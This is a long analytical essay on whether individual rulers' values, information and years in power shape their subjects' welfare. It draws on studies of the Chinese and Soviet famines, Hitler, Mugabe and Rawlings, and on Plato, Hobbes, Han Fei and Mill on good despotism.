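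Suppose each person needs 100 kilos of grain a year. Two provinces with equal populations normally grow 200 and 120 kilos per person, and the state takes everything above 100. If both harvests fall by 15 percent, to 170 and 102, and the state still takes its usual 100 and 20, the more productive province keeps 70 kilos per person and the other keeps 82. People in both provinces starve, although the two together grew more than enough. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths.

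A kind ruler could have inherited the same grain delivery system, so it matters why the state did not adjust deliveries to the poor harvests of 1959 and 1960. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that the state usually did adjust them. When floods struck in 1954, it cut Hubei province's deliveries from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons. Between 1954 and 1962, provinces with worse harvests generally delivered less in every year except 1959 and 1960.

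Fan and colleagues blame the famine on false information. Local officials competed to please Mao with invented harvests, and Shandong province overstated its 1958 output by about 300 percent. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture, after allowing for some exaggeration, guaranteed Mao 375 million tons of grain, but the true figure was about 200 million. China planted less grain the next year and exported a record 4.2 million tons. Provincial officials were already returning grain to starving villages in 1959, but the central government did not direct relief to the worst-hit provinces until 1961. This suggests that provincial officials knew about the famine long before central leaders understood its scale.

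Ambition may have made the officials take too much grain. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) reported that the state took more grain from provinces whose leaders were alternate members of the party's Central Committee and hoped for full membership. But in 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, which had published the paper, warned that errors may make its core findings unreliable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared leaders ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, and again found a difference in how much grain they took. This is a better design, since leaders close to the line should be similar in other ways, but China had fewer than thirty provinces, so few leaders can have been close to it.

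Mao had done much to create the ignorance that Fan and colleagues describe. In 1958 he made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who wanted slower industrialisation, confess their mistakes. At a party meeting in Lushan in July and August 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a letter criticising the Leap and the false harvest reports. Mao purged him and began a new campaign against "rightists". Officials took this as a warning and continued to report large harvests. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

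Scholars disagree about whether Mao knowingly accepted these deaths. In March 1959 he said it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. The historian Frank Dikötter takes this literally, while critics read it as a metaphor for cutting the number of industrial projects. Fan and colleagues think Mao did not know the scale of the famine, since peasants were his political base and he reversed his policies after learning of it. They say he first learned in October 1960 of the disaster in Xinyang, where at least a million people died.

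Mao's ignorance only partly excuses him. Some reports of grain shortages reached Beijing in 1959, and the central government told the provinces to find their own solutions. After the news from Xinyang, Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which he could have done a year earlier. He may not have wanted anyone to starve, but he put his own authority ahead of finding out whether people were starving.

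### Ukraine, 1932–33

Stalin had fewer illusions about the Soviet famine of 1932–33, which killed about seven million people, roughly 40 percent of them in Ukraine. No document shows that he ordered a famine there. The historians Davies and Wheatcroft attribute Ukraine's high death rate to bad weather and the region's importance for farming, not to any special hostility toward Ukrainians.

*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) tested this explanation with figures from 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Ukraine harvested 9.1 million tons of grain in 1932, and the state took 4.2 million. That left rural people with about 0.5 kilos each a day, when they needed about 0.78. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had 1.01 kilos. The other republics grew enough to feed themselves.

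Markevich and colleagues compared provinces with similar harvests per person but different shares of ethnic Ukrainians. Death rates were higher where Ukrainians made up a larger share of the population. They estimate that a province populated entirely by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than a province with none. Harvest size made no clear difference to death rates. If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92 percent lower in Ukraine and 77 percent lower across the three republics.

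Nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity, so these figures are inferred from where people lived, and 19 provinces is a small sample. But the same pattern appeared among districts within provinces, and among provinces outside Ukraine. Markevich and colleagues also found that, where harvests were similar, the state took more grain from provinces with more Ukrainians, which explains about half of the additional deaths.

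Ukrainians were the largest ethnic group on the best farmland and had fiercely resisted collective farming. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the Bolsheviks repressed them to control agriculture, so this bias need not mean that Stalin hated them. In August 1932 Stalin warned that the government could "lose Ukraine". In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving. In May, with deaths at their peak, Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state. Closing the borders to starving people brought in no grain, and is strong evidence that he gave their lives little weight.

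Another leader might well have avoided the famine. Nikolai Bukharin, whom Stalin defeated in the power struggle of the late 1920s, opposed taking grain by force.

### Hitler and the officials who anticipated him

Milton Himmelfarb's 1984 essay "No Hitler, No Holocaust" makes the best-known claim that one man's values caused a mass killing. Antisemitism was old and widespread in Europe, and had often led to persecution without an attempt to kill every Jew. Himmelfarb argued that antisemitism made the Holocaust possible, but that Hitler chose to carry it out and was not forced to.

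The historian Ian Kershaw emphasised how much Hitler's subordinates did without detailed orders. He took the phrase "working towards the Führer" from a 1934 speech in which a Nazi official told colleagues to work out what Hitler would want and do it without waiting for instructions. Officials who did so could gain promotion, and they competed to propose harsher measures. When the parents of a severely disabled child asked Hitler to allow its death, officials in his private chancellery expanded the case into a programme for killing disabled children. In a parallel programme, officials gassed about 70,000 adults before Hitler halted it in August 1941, after public protests, but killings by other methods continued.

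Kershaw's account supports Himmelfarb's more than it contradicts it. Officials could anticipate Hitler's wishes only because he had made them clear for years, and under another leader, equally ambitious officials would have pursued different aims. Kershaw thought it highly unlikely that Germany would have committed genocide without Hitler. Eager subordinates therefore magnify the effect of a ruler's values, much as ability does. They also make his role harder to prove, since he may never sign an order.

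The political scientist Benjamin Valentino extended the argument to other countries in *Final Solutions* (2004), whose cases include the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia and Rwanda. He argued that small groups of leaders chose mass killing as a means to goals such as remaking society or defeating guerrillas. These leaders needed enough armed men to do the killing and little resistance from everyone else, but they did not need most of the public to hate the victims. Valentino concentrated on countries where mass killing happened, so it is hard to tell how often leaders with the same goals held back. If he is right, a leader's values matter even when killing is only a means, because a leader who cared about the victims would reject it.

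### What changed when rulers died

Stalin died of a stroke on 5 March 1953, and the Soviet prison system changed within weeks. An amnesty on 27 March led to the release of about 1.2 million of the system's 2.5 million prisoners. In early April the new leaders freed a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom the police had falsely accused of plotting to murder Soviet officials. The police minister, Lavrenty Beria, also banned the torture of prisoners. The amnesty excluded most political prisoners with long sentences, who had to wait until 1954 or later, and troops shot prisoners who rebelled in the camps.

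Stalin's successors inherited the same party, police and camps, so changed institutions can't explain these early releases. Different values don't explain them well either, since Beria had run the secret police during some of its worst crimes and the other leaders had helped to carry out the terror. The change of leaders had a very large effect, but much of it may have come from beliefs and incentives. Beria told his colleagues that most of the prisoners posed no serious danger to the state. The leaders also had reason to fear becoming victims of another round of terror, whereas Stalin had been the one person safe from it.

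One ruler's death cannot show what usually happens when rulers die. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken studied assassinations, which they had left out of their earlier study of growth. They compared successful attempts with failed ones, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, for example, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. His designated successor was Hermann Göring, and nobody can know how many lives Hitler's death would have saved.

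Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed their target. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Killing democratic leaders had no such effect. The results for war were mixed, with some signs that assassinations intensified small conflicts and shortened larger ones. Some of the gap in democracy may arise because autocrats who survive an attempt tighten their control. The study found that an autocrat's survival matters for institutions, but it did not measure killings by the state and so cannot show how much repression depends on that survival.

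### Personalist rule and human rights scores

Repression tends to increase as one person gains control of an autocracy. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, found this using a new measure of how concentrated power is in the ruler. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* suggests this is partly because security forces under a ruler's personal control are more likely to attack protesters. Officers who owe their posts to the ruler may expect to lose everything if the ruler falls.

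Part of the link between personalist rule and repression could arise because a failed coup leads to both, giving a ruler an excuse to take personal command of the army and a reason to arrest enemies. The average link also doesn't show how much individual rulers matter, since removing constraints should give both kind and cruel rulers more freedom to act on their values.

Studies of leaders' deaths have estimated how much economic growth depends on who rules, but no good study has done the same for human rights scores. The nearest work compares leaders with different backgrounds. Adil Yıldız found that leaders who had won a rebellion were less likely to respect human rights, while those who had lost one were more likely to. Having been a rebel had no effect in itself. Victors also tend to have a loyal army and beaten enemies, so their convictions may not explain the difference.

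Thorsen (2020), in *Only In It for Power and Wealth*, came closer to measuring values by using obituaries to classify dictators' motives and comparing these with repression. But obituary writers, like the experts who rate leaders' personalities, know how the reign turned out and may infer the motive from the killing. A better test would compare killings and torture before and after rulers' natural deaths, leaving out the first months after each death, when a successor may crack down simply to secure power.

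### Why harm can be larger than benefit

The worst rulers probably make a bigger difference than the best. Seretse Khama is estimated to have contributed more to his country's economic growth than any other leader since 1950, enough to make people in Botswana about 56 percent richer after his 14 years in office than they would otherwise have been. Pol Pot's government caused the deaths of a fifth or more of Cambodia's population in less than four years.

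A ruler can destroy a group faster than they can make a country prosperous, because destruction needs less cooperation. It takes some armed men and a way to keep the victims from escaping. Prosperity depends on millions of people working, investing and learning, and bad courts or worthless money can undo the benefits of good schools. The deaths are also permanent, whereas lost income can recover under the next ruler.

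Growth figures alone do not establish this asymmetry, because slower average growth in autocracies could explain the surplus of bad records that Rizio and Skali found. Death tolls are better evidence but can also mislead, because people notice a famine that happens more readily than one that a ruler prevents. Life expectancy in China rose by more than 20 years under Mao despite the famine, so better sanitation and health care may have saved more people than the famine killed.

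However, the ruler probably wasn't responsible for most of those saved lives. Death rates fell in poor countries under very different rulers as vaccines and basic hygiene spread. By contrast, few other rulers would have caused a famine like China's in 1959–61. Some of the greatest benefits rulers bring also come from ending harm done by a predecessor, as when Deng let farmers divide the collective fields.

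Statistical studies can miss harm on this scale because it is rare. Suppose that nine rulers in ten each save 100,000 lives and the tenth kills 2 million people. The net loss then averages 110,000 lives per ruler, even though most rulers save lives. A random sample of ten rulers would have about a one in three chance of including none of the killers, in which case the data would suggest that rulers save lives on average.

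## How rulers change over long tenures

In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote that "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". If he was right, a ruler's values at the start of a reign are a poor guide to how subjects will live twenty years later. But a ruler can govern worse over time for at least five reasons, only one of which is a change in values.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
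|---|---|
| The ruler's values change | Subjects fare worse although the ruler's powers, advice, health and safety are the same as before |
| Constraints fall away | Harm rises when parliament, party or rivals can no longer block the ruler, and falls if they recover |
| Information gets worse | Policies fail by the ruler's own standards, and the ruler reverses them on learning the truth |
| Age or illness | Old rulers do badly even when they are new to office |
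| Fear of losing office grows | Harm follows lost votes, plots and revolts |

Several of these can be true of the same ruler.

### Growth under long-serving rulers

In *The Dictator Effect* (2012), Papaioannou and van Zanden studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. They estimated that annual growth per person falls by 0.13 percentage points for each extra year a ruler stays in office. Over twenty years that comes to 2.6 points, more than the 1.5-point gap Jones and Olken estimated between a good leader and an average one. Inflation also rose with years in office, and institutions became less democratic.

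The sample includes elected leaders, who tend to leave sooner, but controlling for the Polity score barely changed the result. The estimate also holds investment constant, so it understates the decline if long-serving rulers frighten investors away. The decline was about twice as fast under single-party regimes as under monarchies and personalist regimes, and did not appear in oil-producing countries. When the researchers added Latin America to the sample, they found the decline only in young states.

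Papaioannou and van Zanden first suggested that ageing rulers plunder because they expect fewer years in power, or that they make mistakes because nobody tells them the truth. In the published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), they kept the second explanation but replaced the first with a "winner effect", a change in the ruler's personality. Slower growth fits all three explanations, so it cannot show which is right.

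Jones and Olken found no sign of such a decline in their study of leaders who died in office. If growth fell by 0.13 points a year, the death of a ruler after twenty years should raise it by a little under 2 points, because the successor would start afresh. But neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth changed after his death, even among autocrats. This is evidence against both age and long tenure as causes of slow growth, but it isn't strong, because a rough calculation suggests that a test on 57 deaths would detect a decline of that size only about half the time.

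Subjects' property may become safer as an autocrat's reign goes on. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996) used six measures of how secure property was. One was the share of a country's money held in banks rather than in cash, since people use banks only if they trust that nobody will seize their deposits. Within countries, five of the six measures improved the longer an autocrat stayed in power. A democratic leader's time in office made little difference.

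This is probably because autocrats are least secure at the start, when they have most to gain from seizing what they can. Clague and colleagues calculated that an autocrat faced a 32 percent chance of a coup attempt in the first year and 20 percent in the second, but less than 10 percent in most years after the sixth. *Property rights in dictatorships* argues that expropriation is more likely where rulers fear losing power, and reports that monarchies protect property relatively well. On this evidence, rulers usually become less afraid of losing power as their reign goes on, although a particular ruler may face a new threat late in the reign.

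The findings on growth and on property conflict less than they seem. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of years in power, so going from one year to five counts as much as going from five to 25. Their estimated curve can level off but can't turn down, so it wouldn't show a decline late in a long reign. The straight line that Papaioannou and van Zanden used can't show an improvement followed by a decline either. Property might become safer in a ruler's first decade, and growth might suffer in the third. Grier (2007) reports that growth in autocracies rises with the age of the regime for about the first 30 years, but a regime can outlast several rulers.

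### Which rulers last

Comparing new rulers with long-serving ones can mislead because some kinds of ruler are more likely to stay in power. Suppose that 100 rulers take power, half of them ruthless and half mild, and that 5 percent of the ruthless and 20 percent of the mild lose office each year. After ten years, about 30 ruthless rulers and 5 mild ones remain. The share of ruthless rulers has risen from 50 to about 85 percent without any ruler changing, but the comparison would suggest that power had corrupted them.

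Better rulers can also stay in power longer, which would make long tenure look beneficial. Clague and colleagues worried that skilful autocrats might both protect property and last longer, so they added the total length of each autocrat's reign to their analysis. If lasting rulers were better from the start, total length should predict how safe property was, and years served so far should stop mattering. Total length had no clear effect, while property still became safer with years served on five of the six measures. This is a sensible check, though two rulers with equally long reigns may still differ in many ways.

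Luck can also make rulers seem to get worse over time, because those who last tend to have had lucky starts, like the two-term leaders in Berry and Fowler's imaginary case. Papaioannou and van Zanden plot incomes under four long-serving rulers: Félix Houphouët-Boigny in Côte d'Ivoire, Mobutu in Zaire, Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. Incomes tended to do well at first and later fell sharply. Luck running out would explain a return to ordinary growth, but not the deep falls in income in these four countries.

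### Loyal ministers and bad news

A ruler can do more harm over time without becoming less kind, if the people around them become less able or less honest. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained in 2011 why a ruler might deliberately trade competence for loyalty by appointing mediocre ministers. The political scientist Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of this trade-off in autocracies.

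In a hypothetical example, plotters regularly ask a minister to help them overthrow the ruler. One plot in five would succeed with his help, and joining a plot that fails means death. An incompetent minister can't tell which plots would succeed, so joining any of them carries an 80 percent chance of death, and he stays loyal. A competent minister can recognise a plot that would succeed and joins it. His judgement would make him useful in running the country, but it also makes him dangerous to the ruler.

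A vulnerable ruler therefore has the strongest reason to appoint an incompetent minister. Subjects get worse policy as a result, and how much of this harm a ruler accepts depends partly on the ruler's values. A ruler who cared more about subjects might appoint the competent minister and accept the risk. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's two creators, describes it as a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

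The model alone does not predict that advice gets worse with time. If coups are most likely in the first few years, it implies that rulers will appoint their weakest ministers then and better ones later. Advice could still get worse as rulers remove more of the people who disagree with them. A ruler who comes to power with twenty colleagues and dismisses an outspoken one each year will have only the quiet ones left after a decade or two. Papaioannou and van Zanden describe a similar process, in which a ruler who begins as the head of a team gradually replaces its independent members with relatives.

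Fear also stops rulers from finding out whom to trust. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more power a ruler has to punish disloyalty, the more carefully people hide it, so the ruler can't tell from their praise who is loyal. A single purge, that of Peng Dehuai, made officials' reports about the harvest similarly unreliable only ten years into Mao's rule. The quality of a ruler's information may depend more on how the ruler treats critics than on years in office.

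### How one person takes control

Many autocrats begin with colleagues who could remove them. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz argue in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) that a ruler can take power from these colleagues more easily when they are divided. A ruler might give one faction's posts to another, then put a relative in charge of the police. Each step makes the next safer for the ruler because fewer people can punish it. A ruler may therefore behave much worse over time even if their goals stay the same.

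Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, estimated how this concentration of power affects economic growth. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in autocracies where institutions shared power, and 1.37 percent in personalist autocracies. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

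Those averages could mislead, because personalist rulers may take over countries that were already doing badly, so Blattman and colleagues compared each country with itself under different regimes and adjusted for its income in the previous four years. On one measure of how far a ruler had consolidated power, a move from shared to personalist autocracy lowered income by about 1 percent in the first year. Autocracies with shared power did about as well as democracies.

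The result depends heavily on who counts as a personalist ruler. Only two of the six measures showed a clear growth penalty, and a third did so with some other sets of income figures. The measures often disagree, for example on whether Mao was a personalist ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's measure of gradual change, which tracks a ruler's control over the security forces and the ruling party, showed no penalty, so it is hard to say that each further step towards one-man rule slows growth.

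Where the penalty appeared, it remained after the researchers controlled for the leader's time in office, which suggests that concentrated power does harm beyond any effect of long tenure. Under the measure of consolidated power, personalist rule was associated with lower private investment. Under a measure based on how many bodies could veto the ruler, it was associated instead with lower school enrolment and more child deaths, outcomes that may matter more to subjects than growth.

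### Power in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether power changes people because researchers can assign power at random, whereas in real politics selfish people may be keener to get it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran two experiments with real money, one with 478 people and the other with 240. The participants came from a Swiss university, according to Government Executive (2014).

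In an experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could enrich themselves, but every 5 units they gained cost their followers 6, so the group as a whole became poorer. Giving leaders more followers made them more corrupt, and so did giving them more options to choose from. The researchers defined corruption as abusing power for personal gain against social norms.

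One mathematical account assumes that leaders feel some discomfort when they take more than people consider fair, and that power reduces this discomfort. If each step beyond the fair amount gains a leader 5 units but causes discomfort worth 7, the leader stops at the fair amount. If power reduces the discomfort to 3, the leader takes more, which would reflect a real change in values. But a leader whose discomfort was only 3 all along would also take more if the rules allowed more steps. So if leaders take more when given more options, that alone doesn't show that power changed what they wanted.

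The second experiment comes closer to testing Acton's claim because it followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who were given more power and whose testosterone was already higher before the experiment. These results suggest that good character at the start does not guarantee good behavior later. However, leaders may take more in later rounds after noticing that nobody punishes it. A few rounds with students are also very different from decades of rule. Mead (2018) adds that not everyone with power misuses it.

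Much of the earlier research is weaker. Bendahan and colleagues criticise experiments that only asked people to imagine or remember having power, since participants may guess what the researcher expects. In one famous experiment of this kind, people who recalled having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. Psychologists took this to mean that power makes people ignore others' points of view. When about twenty laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2016 project called Many Labs 3, they found no such effect.

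In 2009 David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson studied a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and proposed that power can bring on a "hubris syndrome". Its signs include excessive confidence in one's own judgement, contempt for advice and a loss of contact with reality, and it usually fades after the person leaves office. The description fits many rulers, but it relies on biographers who know how things turned out, and an arrogant prime minister may have been arrogant long before taking office. Diaries and interviews from before and after a leader's time in power would be better evidence than accounts of that time alone.

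### Mugabe and Rawlings

Robert Mugabe, who led Zimbabwe from independence in 1980 until 2017, seems to fit Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt. Many people remember him as a liberator who became a tyrant. In his first years he preached reconciliation, kept white ministers in his cabinet and more than doubled the number of children in primary school.

But the worst killing of Mugabe's rule also began in his first decade. From 1983 an army brigade trained by North Koreans killed thousands of civilians, perhaps as many as 20,000, mostly in Matabeleland, where his rival Joshua Nkomo drew his support. Mugabe had arranged the training within months of taking office, so long tenure can't explain his willingness to kill subjects who supported a rival. In 1987 Nkomo agreed to merge his party into Mugabe's, and Mugabe became president with much greater powers.

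During the 1990s the economy weakened and Mugabe faced growing discontent. When veterans of the independence war protested angrily in 1997, he bought them off with large payments that the government could not afford, and the currency collapsed. The next year he sent troops to an expensive war in Congo. He was in his seventies by then, but the payments to the veterans seem to reflect political worry more than confusion.

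In February 2000 Mugabe lost a referendum on a new constitution, his first national defeat. Within weeks, veterans began to occupy white-owned farms with his government's support, and gangs attacked opposition supporters. The constitution's strong protection of white farmers' land had ended in 1990, so if that had been the main constraint, Mugabe could have seized the farms years earlier. The timing suggests that he acted because he feared losing office. Farm output fell sharply, the government printed money, and official inflation passed 200 million percent in 2008. Mugabe came second in the first round of that year's presidential election, and kept the presidency only after violence drove his opponent out of the run-off.

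In 2009 Mugabe had to share power with the opposition, which took over the finance ministry. Zimbabwe gave up its own currency for foreign ones, and the economy grew quickly. Some of this growth was recovery from a very low point, but it happened under the same president, who was 85 and had ruled for almost three decades. Constraints on Mugabe made more difference to Zimbabweans' incomes than his age or years in office. By 2015 age was plainly affecting him, and he read parliament a speech he had given the month before. The army removed him in 2017, at 93, after he dismissed his vice president in a struggle over whether his wife would succeed him.

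Jerry Rawlings of Ghana changed in the opposite direction. He was an air force officer who first seized power for a few months in 1979, when firing squads executed three former heads of state. He took over again at the end of 1981 and ruled for 19 years. His early rule was violent and the economy was collapsing, but from 1983 he accepted reforms backed by foreign lenders, and growth recovered. He allowed rival parties in 1992 and won two elections. His party lost the presidency in December 2000, the same year Mugabe lost his referendum, and Rawlings handed over power the following month.

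Rawlings may have had better values than Mugabe, but leaving office was also less risky for him. Ghana's 1992 constitution limited presidents to two terms and protected the leaders of past coups from prosecution, so Rawlings could retire safely at 53. In Zimbabwe, a new government might have reopened inquiries into the killings in Matabeleland, despite the amnesties Mugabe had declared.

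## Why good despots are said to be rare, ill-informed and short-lived

Acton's maxim is one of several objections to good despotism, or absolute rule by a wise and well-meaning person. Philosophers raised most of the other objections long before him. They accepted that such a ruler might govern well, but argued that few people are fit for the role, that power corrupts those who are, that no one person can know enough, and that worse successors inherit the same powers. These are all factual claims that evidence could refute.

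### The case for one good ruler

Plato gave the most famous defence of rule by the wise. In Book 5 of *The Republic*, written in about 375 BC, Socrates says that states will be badly governed until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. In Book 6, he argues that only philosophers grasp what is eternal and unchanging. This includes what is truly good, which rulers must know in order to pursue it. Besides wisdom, Plato required that rulers own no private property, have no private families, and take charge at about fifty after decades of study and lower office.

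Plato, in *Statesman*, goes further and argues that an expert ruler needs no laws (292–297). Doctors are doctors because of what they know, whether or not the patient consents or they follow written rules. Ruling is also a form of expertise, he says, so the only true government is rule by people who have it. Laws are a poor substitute because people and circumstances differ, while a law treats everyone alike, like a trainer who sets one routine for a whole class. If a doctor left written instructions before a journey and returned to find that conditions had changed, it would be ridiculous to insist on the old instructions.

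Aristotle, Plato's pupil, thought comparing rulers to doctors was misleading (*Politics* 3.16). Doctors usually have nothing to gain by treating a patient badly, whereas officials often act from spite or favouritism. A patient who suspected that enemies had bribed the doctor would rather be treated by the textbook.

Aristotle still allowed one exception (3.13 and 3.17). If one person's virtue and political ability exceeded everyone else's combined, he thought it would be wrong to exile that person or make them take turns being ruled, and the only fair course would be for everyone to obey willingly. Being wiser than any other citizen would not be enough, because Aristotle also thought that many ordinary people deliberating together might judge better than a few excellent ones, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than one provided by a single person.

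Thomas Hobbes defended monarchy without assuming an exceptional ruler. In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, chapter 19 of his *Leviathan* (1651), he assumed that most rulers put their own interest first when it conflicts with the public's. He argued that a king's interest coincides with the public's because no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are poor or weak, whereas a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treachery or civil war than from public prosperity. This is an early version of Olson's encompassing interest, and it fails in the same cases, such as when a king expects a short reign.

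The political theorist Daniel Bell defends rule by the able, though not by one person, in *The China Model* (2015). He argues that a large country can combine local elections with top leaders chosen for intellectual ability, social skills and virtue, after examinations and long testing in lower posts. He argues for selecting top leaders this way because voters are often badly informed and have little reason to consider people who cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations. Bell presents this mixed system as an ideal that China's actual system falls well short of.

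### Waiting for a sage

Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher who died in 233 BC, argued in chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi* that a state should not count on having an exceptional ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* describes the chapter as defending and improving the ideas of an earlier thinker, Shen Dao. Shen had held that people obey rulers because of their position, not their merit.

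Han Fei argued that sages and monsters each come to the throne about once in a thousand generations, and that almost all other rulers are mediocre. A mediocre ruler, he thought, can keep order with clear laws and the authority of the throne, but not without them. He compared waiting for a sage to waiting for an expert swimmer from the far south to save someone drowning in central China. He concluded that a state that abandons law and waits for a sage will have a thousand generations of disorder for each one of order, while a state that relies on law will have the reverse.

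Han Fei's argument for settled laws depends on sages being rare, but they need not be nearly as rare as he thought. Suppose subjects' welfare under settled laws scores 0 in every reign. Without laws, a sage raises it to 10, a mediocre ruler lowers it to −2 and a monster lowers it to −50. If one ruler in twenty is a monster, more than a third would have to be sages before giving up the laws raised average welfare.

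Others have agreed that good despots are scarce. Plato argued in *Statesman* that a city of a thousand men could not produce even fifty first-rate draughts players, let alone fifty experts in ruling. Mill claimed in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), without giving evidence, that for every despot who occasionally reforms an abuse, 99 only create abuses.

Bell's proposal suggests that a state can search for able rulers instead of waiting for them, but those already in power run the search. The political scientists Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu reported in 2012 that fast growth in an official's province did not lead to a higher rank in China's Central Committee, while education, revenue collection and ties to top leaders did. Later research found that economic results counted for more in promotions at the county level than higher up. A system may therefore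 reward competence in its lower ranks but loyalty near the top, where competence matters most to the country.

Virtue is even harder to select for than competence, because an ambitious official can fake it for decades. Han Fei's premise would be false if a selection procedure could reliably identify wise and kind people before they had power, and if those in power could not corrupt the procedure. Good results under one or two leaders would not show that such a procedure exists, because even a long record of growth can be mostly luck.

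Han Fei's solution has a similar weakness. He wanted to keep autocracy but protect it from bad autocrats. In *Submerged by Absolute Power*, Pines (2013) argues that Han Fei saw the ruler's inadequacy as the greatest threat to the ruler's authority, and that his remedy was to give the ruler almost no personal part in making policy. This shifted real power to the ministers, whom Han Fei had spent much of his book warning against, even though laws can make a mediocre ruler harmless only if someone applies them honestly.

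### Whether anyone can bear absolute power

Even a wise ruler might not stay good for long. In *Laws*, his last work, Plato argues that good government requires someone who understands that the public interest comes first and who keeps acting on that understanding (9.875). He thought that this understanding was difficult to reach and that no human being with unaccountable power could keep acting on it, because they would eventually give in to the desire for pleasure and gain. He concluded that states should settle for the second best, the rule of law, even though laws cannot allow for every case.

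In a myth Plato recounts, the god Cronos knew that no human could control all human affairs without becoming arrogant and unjust, so he appointed spirits to rule over people, just as people, not oxen, are in charge of oxen (4.713). Plato also compares giving supreme power to a young and unaccountable person to putting too large a sail on a ship (3.691). He admires Sparta for dividing power among two kings, a council of 28 elders and a board of magistrates called ephors.

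Plato still held that the best state arises when the greatest power and wisdom meet in one person (4.712), and that someone born with a divine gift for ruling would need no laws. But he had become more pessimistic about whether such people exist.

A single exception would disprove the literal claim that nobody can bear absolute power. The Greek city of Mytilene gave Pittacus supreme power in the early sixth century BC to end its civil conflicts, and ancient writers report that he gave it up after ten years. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius ruled for 19 years and seems to have remained conscientious to the end. But Plato's conclusion holds despite a few exceptions. If even half of well-meaning rulers went bad, it would be very risky for a state to trust one with everything.

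These exceptions are also imperfect tests of Plato's claim. Marcus needed the loyalty of his legions and the cooperation of the Senate, so his good behavior doesn't show what he would have done if no one could overthrow him. The modern evidence that power changes people's values, rather than freeing them to act on values they already had, is weak. Better evidence against Plato would come from people who had absolute power without seeking it and treated their subjects as well in their third decade as in their first. Hereditary monarchs are the obvious candidates, but many grew up among people who never contradicted them.

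### What one ruler can know

Even a ruler with perfect motives could starve a province by believing a false harvest report. Mill argued in chapter 3 that people who wish for a good despot are really wishing for an all-seeing one. The despot would have to know in detail how every branch of government was working in every district, with the same 24 hours a day as everyone else. A despot who delegates instead has to pick out many honest and able officials, as well as the few people good enough to supervise them. Choosing them well also takes knowledge that the despot may not have.

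Hobbes argued that a monarch is better informed than an assembly because a monarch can ask anyone for advice, of any rank, in secret and well before a decision is due. An assembly, he said, hears only its own members, who mostly know more about getting rich than about the matter being decided, and whose speeches stir up feelings without informing anyone. Plato likewise attributed the Persian king Cyrus's success to his willingness to let wise subjects speak freely.

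This reply shows that a monarch can consult the right people, but not that they will tell the truth. Mao could have asked anyone in China about the 1959 harvest, but after the purge of Peng Dehuai few officials would have risked an honest answer. Hobbes admitted that flatterers are a serious problem for monarchs, but replied only that orators mislead assemblies too.

Mill's argument therefore depends more on whether a ruler can get honest information from people who have reason to fear him than on the ruler's limited time. A prime minister is just as short of time as a king, but newspapers, opposition parties and voters report failures without being asked. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Critics dispute some cases, but China, which had neither democracy nor a free press, suffered a severe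 famine in 1959–61.

A kind despot could imitate these arrangements by allowing a free press, elected councils and local self-government. Mill thought this would be unstable because public opinion would sooner or later turn against one of the despot's policies. The despot would then have to give way and become a constitutional king in all but name, silence the critics, or face a lasting conflict with the people.

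That dilemma is overstated, because a ruler can give way on some matters and not on others. Hong Kong's legislature had no elected members until 1985, but its British governors tolerated a fairly free press and often responded to criticism. However, the governors answered to ministers in London, so nobody in Hong Kong held absolute power. Mill's premise would be false if a ruler could learn how subjects live without relying on frightened people, or could convince them that honesty was safe. Convincing them is difficult for an absolute ruler because subjects know that he can withdraw the promise at any time.

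Mill's main objection was that a despot's subjects would become passive even if the despot had complete knowledge.

### Marcus Aurelius and Commodus

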